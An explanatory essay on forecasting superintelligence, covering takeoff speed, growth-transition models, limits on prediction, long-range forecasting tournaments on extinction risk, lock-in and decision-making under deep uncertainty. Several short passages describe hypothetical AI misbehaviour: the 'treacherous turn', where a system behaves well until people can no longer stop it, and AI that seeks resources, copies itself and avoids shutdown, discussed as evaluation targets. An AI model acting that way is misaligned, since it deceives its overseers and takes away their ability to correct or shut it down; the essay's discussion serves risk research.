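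METR's assessment of Anthropic took about eleven weeks. If every outside assessment took that long, evaluators could complete this many, one after another, during each kind of takeoff:

| Takeoff | Example length | Assessments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Two days | 0 |
| Moderate | One year | 4 |
| Slow | Twenty years | 94 |

If takeoff is fast, useful forecasts have to be made before it starts, because nobody could use its early part to correct a forecast of the rest. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns similarly that institutions would have no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". If takeoff is slow, forecasting superintelligence would become a series of shorter forecasts. Evaluators could check whether slightly superhuman systems sought resources, followed earlier trends or escaped human control, and then revise their expectations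 of stronger systems.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, think this would also improve research on AI safety. Researchers today don't know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work may be useless. Knowing the form could make the work several times more valuable, and wider public concern might produce hundreds of times as much of it. They therefore favour a slow takeoff but think researchers should prepare mainly for a fast one, because early work would matter most in that case.

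Even a slow takeoff would leave room for one kind of surprise, the "treacherous turn", which Cotton-Barratt and Ord mention. A system might behave well while people could still stop it, then change its behaviour once they could not. In that case, many reassuring assessments would be only weak evidence about the next system, because its behaviour would depend on how powerful it was and nobody could safely test it at full power.

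Bostrom had several reasons for expecting a fast transition to superintelligence. Developers might lack only one last insight, whose discovery would carry AI from well below human level to well above it. A new human-level AI might quickly read everything people had written, or its owners might buy it far more hardware. Once the AI did most of the work of improving itself, a point Bostrom called the crossover, feedback could speed up progress further.

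The reading guide's comments call this case weak, on the expectation that developers will use up most easy gains on the way to human level. So far that has largely proved right. Today's models learned from an enormous amount of human writing long before anyone could call them human-level, and companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on hardware. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the idea of one last insight "grossly implausible", since AI had improved slowly but steadily for about 60 years and human intelligence has many parts. Reasoning models make this argument a little less convincing, because one change in training did speed up progress, though it produced a steeper trend rather than a leap past human level.

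That leaves feedback as the main route to a fast takeoff. The reading guide uses Google to show how weak feedback can be. If Google made searching 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they would save only 0.05% of their time. AI now helps AI companies far more than that, as METR found at Anthropic, but still far too little for a takeoff in days. Recent evidence fits a moderate or slow takeoff better than a fast one. But that evidence comes from systems that still need people, and in Bostrom's account, the fastest growth begins only after the crossover.

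### Is superintelligence a coherent target?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, reject the question as posed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". They argue that people owe their abilities more to their tools than to their biology, and that AI is one of those tools. On this view, an advance in AI often makes both machines and the people they are compared with more capable.

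Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* list three kinds of limit on human performance. In chess, which he thinks is unlike most tasks, the limit is computation, so a machine that searches more positions can far outperform people. In writing, the limits come from the task itself, and in medical research they come from current knowledge of the body.

The objection about tools is a good reason to name the baseline, but it doesn't make the idea incoherent. A forecaster could ask whether an AI alone does better than experts who use the best AI of the year before. Chess shows that the answer can be yes. In 1993 Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers enter tournaments, and for some years such teams could beat computers playing alone. The best programs are now so strong that a human partner probably adds little. People disagree about how many important tasks resemble chess,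 and experiments can test this one task at a time.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that test their view. They do not expect AI to meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, especially when the trained people work in teams with simple tools. They suspect the best human forecasters are already close to the "irreducible error". Even an ideal forecaster can't get a perfect Brier score of zero on events that the available information leaves uncertain.

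The blogger Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for good Brier scores, so there is no reason to think they have reached the maximum possible accuracy. *AI is not normal technology* forecasts that events will soon disprove both predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute claims that models have probably caught up with superforecasters. If so, that test is closer, but parity is still consistent with a ceiling just above the best people. If models pulled far ahead of well-equipped human teams on the same questions, that would show that the irreducible error in forecasting is not near human level.

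Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim they can forecast further ahead than their opponents. They say it would have been useful at the start of the Industrial Revolution to think about an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They also say Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 was remarkably accurate on the technology and mostly wrong on its social effects. Their view implies that forecasts of capability are the most reliable, followed by the claim that deployment will stay gradual, and that forecasts of a world transformed by a certain year are unreliable. They decline to make any forecasts of that last kind. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", so averaging their view with Bostrom's would give a future that neither side expects.

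### Hanson's growth transitions

Robin Hanson uses the same history to justify a numerical forecast. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divides the human past into three eras of roughly steady growth. The hunting population doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming population about every 900. The industrial economy doubles about every 15. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. If machines that could do most human mental work caused another speed-up in that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson's article gives a week to a month, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

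This method avoids Vinge's problem because it doesn't require predicting what a superior mind would think. Hanson says that machines about as capable as people would be enough to produce the growth he forecasts. He expected them to be computer copies of human brains. Language models have come much closer than brain copies to matching people so far, but the forecast doesn't depend on the kind of machine.

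The method can be tested on the past. Suppose a forecaster in the farming era knew only about the change from hunting to farming. Expecting another 250-fold speed-up, she would have predicted an economy that doubled every 3.6 years. That is four times faster than the real one, a tolerable error for a forecast from a single case. Her date for the change, however, would have been useless. By Hanson's count, the hunting economy doubled nine times before farming replaced it, and the farming economy doubled seven times before industry replaced it. She would therefore have expected industry two doublings, or about 1,800 years, too late.

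Hanson's dates have the same weakness. The industrial economy had doubled about ten times by 2008, so the next transition looked due by comparison with earlier human eras. He put it at around 2075 by comparison with animal brains, which doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, but six more doublings at 15 years each would take until almost 2100. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Hanson's blog, adds that each transition took less time than one doubling in the era before it. If the next one follows the pattern, it would take less than 15 years.

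Two transitions are a very small sample, and Hanson chose where to divide the eras after seeing the data. He says people would be fools to expect all the patterns to continue, but also foolish to ignore them. That seems right, since the past transitions are a reason to take a large speed-up seriously but are too few to give it a reliable probability or date.

### Limits on any mind

Some predictions about superintelligence follow from physics and hold however intelligent the machine is. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about a ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks. Nobody can measure the ball's position to better than the width of an atom, so no mind could predict its path beyond 12 bounces.

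The calculation also shows that, in systems like this, even enormously better instruments or intellect would extend a forecast only modestly. Someone who measured the ball to a tenth of a millimetre could predict between three and four bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine more bounces.

But limits on what a superintelligence can predict are weak evidence of limits on its power, because control is often easier than prediction. A good pinball player waits for the ball and hits it again, rather than working out 12 bounces in advance. Yudkowsky's friend could take a wrong turn and still reach the airport. A superintelligence that could not foresee next year's politics might still get what it wanted by responding to each event faster and better than people could.

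Experiments set a less definite limit. The writer Kevin Kelly, whose objection appears in the reading guide, argues that slower processes would soon hold up faster thinking. A trial that measures five-year survival, for example, takes five years. Under the bottleneck formula, instant thinking would only double the speed of a project that spent half its time on experiments. But the limit depends partly on intelligence, because a better mind might need fewer experiments or find an early sign in the blood that predicts survival.

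Institutions probably set the weakest limit. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI can't remove legal and organisational barriers by improving its own design. But people can remove them, and may want to if the benefits are large or a rival country has already done so. A forecaster who relies on an approval process as a limit therefore has to predict what governments will choose to do, whereas a physical limit such as the speed of light holds in any scenario.

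These arguments leave some predictions in much better condition than others:

| Prediction about a superintelligence | What it relies on | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| It would beat any person at chess | A known goal in a closed game | None |
| It could not predict a pinball's path beyond about 12 bounces | Physics | None |
| It would seek resources, whatever it finally wanted | Persistent pursuit of a goal | Whether people would build such a system, and whether they could control it |
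| The economy would grow 60 to 250 times faster | Two past transitions | Whether they form a pattern, and how fast firms would use AI |
| It would invent a particular technology by a particular year | Knowing its ideas in advance | Hardly anyone claims to be able to do this |

The first two are safe mainly because they imply little about the rest of the world. The third is the easiest to investigate now, since researchers can test whether existing models gather resources without being asked to. A positive result would be stronger evidence than a negative one, because a model may lack the ability today and gain it later.

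## What can be said about the long-run effects of superintelligence?

The credibility of claims about the world decades after superintelligence arrives depends partly on how well people have forecast anything that far ahead. Specialists have had some success forecasting slow-changing questions in world politics over 25 years, but nobody has a track record of forecasting events that have never happened. Writers on superintelligence therefore rely on growth models or on arguments about what advanced technology would make possible, and their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

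### Old forecasts are hard to grade

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. He worked for Open Philanthropy, which makes such forecasts when deciding on grants. He found a few systematic reviews and commissioned another, but concluded that he could learn little from any of them.

Many old forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 expected automation to have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Other forecasts were precise. In 1980, for example, forecasters expected a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, which makes it easier to forecast, and few of the old exercises included a simple rule for comparison,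 such as extending the trend, to show how hard the question was.

Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises later checked the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. Philip Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments avoided most of these faults, but most of their questions covered only one to six months.

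A commenter in *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a discussion of the review, objects that asking whether long-range forecasting is feasible is too general, because the answer obviously depends on the subject. Anyone can forecast that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years, but nobody can predict who will be the American president in 25 years. The useful evidence comes from questions between those extremes.

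### A test over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) graded forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Each group estimated how likely 21 countries and other actors were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some forecasters were specialists in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

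These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | Nuclear weapons: 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Borders: 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always predict no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Always predict the true frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

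The last rule has an unfair advantage, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often these events would happen. The nuclear specialists still beat it easily at 10 and 25 years. For the 25-year period, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to the others, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists had no advantage on borders.

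Sempere cites 0.07 as a fairly good score for 25-year forecasts. That is the average score of all forecasters on nuclear weapons. The equivalent score on borders is about twice as bad, so accuracy doesn't decline at a single rate as the forecast period gets longer.

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects so that forecasters had some chance of success, and the years they covered were fairly calm, with only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) becoming declared nuclear powers. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a further analysis of the data, suggests that the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good. However, the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, so careful specialists might do better.

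Forecasts of nuclear war are more comparable to forecasts of superintelligence, because a war between nuclear powers would also be a disaster with few or no past cases to learn from. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. Both groups put the chance over a hundred years at about 40%, so knowing which group had the better record doesn't help narrow the long-range estimate.

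Tetlock and colleagues also extrapolated the decline in accuracy beyond 25 years. On their curves, nuclear specialists would still do better after a century than answering 50% to every question, but forecasts of borders would fall to that level after about 50 years. This is a low standard for rare events, because always answering 50% scores 0.25, while predicting no change on the nuclear questions scored a better 0.12 over 25 years. The curves also assume that the world will keep changing in the same way, which people who expect superintelligence dispute.

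### The disagreement about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked people about the far future directly. Its experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100, and then discussed their reasons. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed its four stages to reward explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. These were the median forecasts, the first two rows from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

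| By 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction and of catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

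However, the two groups often agreed about how AI would develop over the next few years. The experts' median forecast for when AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, both too late. Because the two groups had similar records on short-range questions, there is little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

In spring 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week debate between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

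Sceptics and worried participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had begun taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the debate itself changed the forecasts even less than the shift in medians suggests.

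Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The gap also doesn't depend much on whether a few people would survive. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

### Few answers by 2030 would settle it

Participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce the disagreement between the two sides. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations instead of theoretical arguments. The other side would be reassured if no group found this by 2030, because years would have passed without the danger appearing.

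The researchers estimated how much each possible answer would change each person's view and weighted each change by how likely that answer was. For a typical pair, the gap would shrink by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects and many of its capabilities were even less useful.

Even a good question can do little to change a forecast, because the answer that would change someone's mind is often unlikely. In one example from the study, a worried forecaster starts at 25%. A reassuring event would lower her forecast to 6.2%, but she gives that event only a 20% chance. If it doesn't happen, which she considers 80% likely, her forecast rises only to 29.7%.

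The two sides agreed more about the very long run. Both gave a chance of about 90% that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that a wider set of very bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, would occur within the next thousand years. The study changed both the period and the list of outcomes, so it can't show which change brought the answers closer.

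Part of the dispute is about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that decides the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

These differences partly reflect the two sides' different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of many large animals. Both observations are true, and no AI benchmark result can show which is the better guide to superintelligence.

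The researchers chose the study's 22 participants because they disagreed, so it doesn't measure how much experts in general disagree. Someone might also find a better question. A larger batch of the 2022 tournament's forecasts will resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute says one of them is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

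### Growth after full automation

Economists can avoid some of these disputes by asking what would follow if AI could do all work, without saying how likely that is. A common model of output is:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and other capital, L is labour and A is productivity. When α is about 0.4, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 32%, because there are too few people to use the extra machines well. Investment alone therefore can't keep growth going.

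If machines can do everything workers do, an economy can manufacture more labour. The model then becomes:

Y = A × K

Now doubling the machines doubles output. If people invest a share s of output in new machines, and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the economy grows at this rate:

g = s × A − δ

Here A is how much a machine produces in a year compared with what it cost. Suppose people invest 25% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year:

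| Yearly output of a machine | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| A third of its cost | 3.3% |
| Equal to its cost | 20% |
| Twice its cost | 45% |

The first row is close to today's ratio of output to capital, so full automation alone doesn't produce explosive growth, which writers often define as 30% a year. For that, machines would also have to produce about 1.4 times their own cost each year. If they did research as well, A would rise and growth could keep accelerating, as in the models of AI research.

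In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review arguments for and against explosive economic growth. They find it plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but don't think high confidence is justified. Their main uncertainties include regulation and physical bottlenecks.

The objection from scarce inputs can be added to the model. Suppose production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or a mineral, which I'll call N in the equation:

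Y = A × K^0.9 × N^0.1

Each machine now produces less as the number of machines grows. If each machine at first produces output worth its own cost each year, the number of machines initially grows by 20% a year. By the time the number has grown a thousandfold, each machine produces half as much and growth has fallen to 7.5% a year. The thousandfold increase takes about 57 years instead of 35, which would still transform the economy.

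The objection is much stronger if nothing can replace the scarce input. If every unit of output needed a fixed amount of some mineral, growth would stop when the supply ran out, however many machines there were. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, similarly argues that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back the whole economy.

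In growth models, investment stops running into diminishing returns once machines can replace labour and nothing else is scarce. But the modeller has to assume that AI can do physical as well as mental work, that machines are cheap compared with what they produce, and that governments allow them to spread. Growth in output also doesn't show who would benefit. In a competitive market, people couldn't earn more than it cost to use a machine for the same work, so most incomes would depend on who owned the machines or on what governments redistributed.

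### Could institutions last for millions of years?

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't claim that this will happen.

Past institutions changed partly because their leaders died and their successors wanted different things or interpreted the founding aims differently. AI systems don't have to age, and their owners could store exact copies. An institution could then restart an early copy and ask it what the founders meant if a dispute arose. It could also use AI systems loyal to its goals as officials and soldiers, which would make rebellion less likely.

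The argument about storage has a firm mathematical basis. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of a record, and each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given place before the next check. If the institution corrects errors by majority vote, the record stays wrong at that place only if at least five copies have an error there. If errors are independent, the chance is about one in 80 million, and more copies would reduce it further.

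But an institution can fail in many ways besides losing its records. If its chance of failing is p each year, its chance of lasting T years is:

(1 − p)^T

An institution with a 1% risk of failing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk must be no more than about one in 1.4 million. No realistic track record could confirm a risk that low, because an institution with a thousand times that risk would still have about an even chance of surviving its first thousand years.

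The case for such long survival must therefore come from the design of the institution. It depends on people being able to build AI systems that reliably pursue the chosen goals, on the institution becoming strong enough to defeat every rival, and on no hidden flaw affecting all the copies at once. None of these conditions follows from the mathematics of storage. Building such AI systems is an unsolved problem, and whether the institution becomes strong enough depends on politics.

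If the argument is right, forecasting would become easier after such an institution took control, because the world would change less. But its goals could be good or terrible, and forecasters would have to predict which before it existed.

### Choosing a plan without agreed probabilities

People who have to make decisions about AI while disagreeing about these questions can use a range instead of a single probability. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* with a six-sided die. One side has a star, and three others might have one, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes more from this kind of ignorance than from randomness.

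Robust decision making, a method RAND researchers developed for deep uncertainty, starts with possible plans instead of a forecast. Analysts test each plan in many scenarios, often using thousands of computer simulations, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then try to improve the plan or find one that does tolerably well in nearly all scenarios.

Suppose a government can wait, build an emergency system that could halt dangerous AI training, or restrict AI development now. Here are some invented scores out of 100 for how well each choice would turn out:

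| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 60 | 0 | 80 |
| Build an emergency system | 85 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Restrict now | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's score and the best score in the same scenario. Waiting is best if progress slows, but it is 80 points worse than restricting AI if progress accelerates. The emergency system is never more than 20 points behind the best choice, so a government that wanted to minimize its largest regret would build it, and could do so without first agreeing on the probability of each scenario.

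It would still need to agree on the scores and the list of scenarios. Suppose someone adds a takeoff that lasts only days, too fast for the emergency system to work. If waiting scores 0 there, the emergency system 10 and restrictions 80, the largest regrets become 80 for waiting, 70 for the emergency system and 60 for restrictions. Adding this one scenario makes the same rule favour restrictions.

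If the original three scenarios are equally likely whenever the fast takeoff doesn't happen, restrictions have the higher average score only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above about 18%. Officials who can't agree on that chance may still agree on whether it is above 18%. If they can't, they at least know which disagreement matters for the decision.

International bodies have begun to use scenarios too. In *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, also treats both a slowdown and a sharp acceleration by 2030 as plausible. These scenarios are useful for testing plans over the next few years. But they end in 2030 and mostly describe what AI could do, so a government planning for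 superintelligence would have to work out the long-run consequences itself.

### Near and far forecasts compared

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, identify slow feedback and a lack of good short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes as obstacles to forecasting extinction. Both obstacles apply to superintelligence more generally:

| | AI capabilities next year | Long-run effects of superintelligence |
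|---|---|---|
| Data | Repeated measurements of many models | No direct cases, only analogies and models |
| Feedback | Usually within a year | After decades, or too late to use |
| Agreement on models | Most forecasters start from a trend but disagree about which years to fit | People disagree about which analogies and causes matter |
| Spread of answers | In summer 2025, experts and the public gave medians of 31% and 27% for the year-end FrontierMath score | In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters gave medians of 3% and 0.38% for extinction by AI; two groups chosen for their disagreement gave 20% and 0.12% for existential catastrophe |
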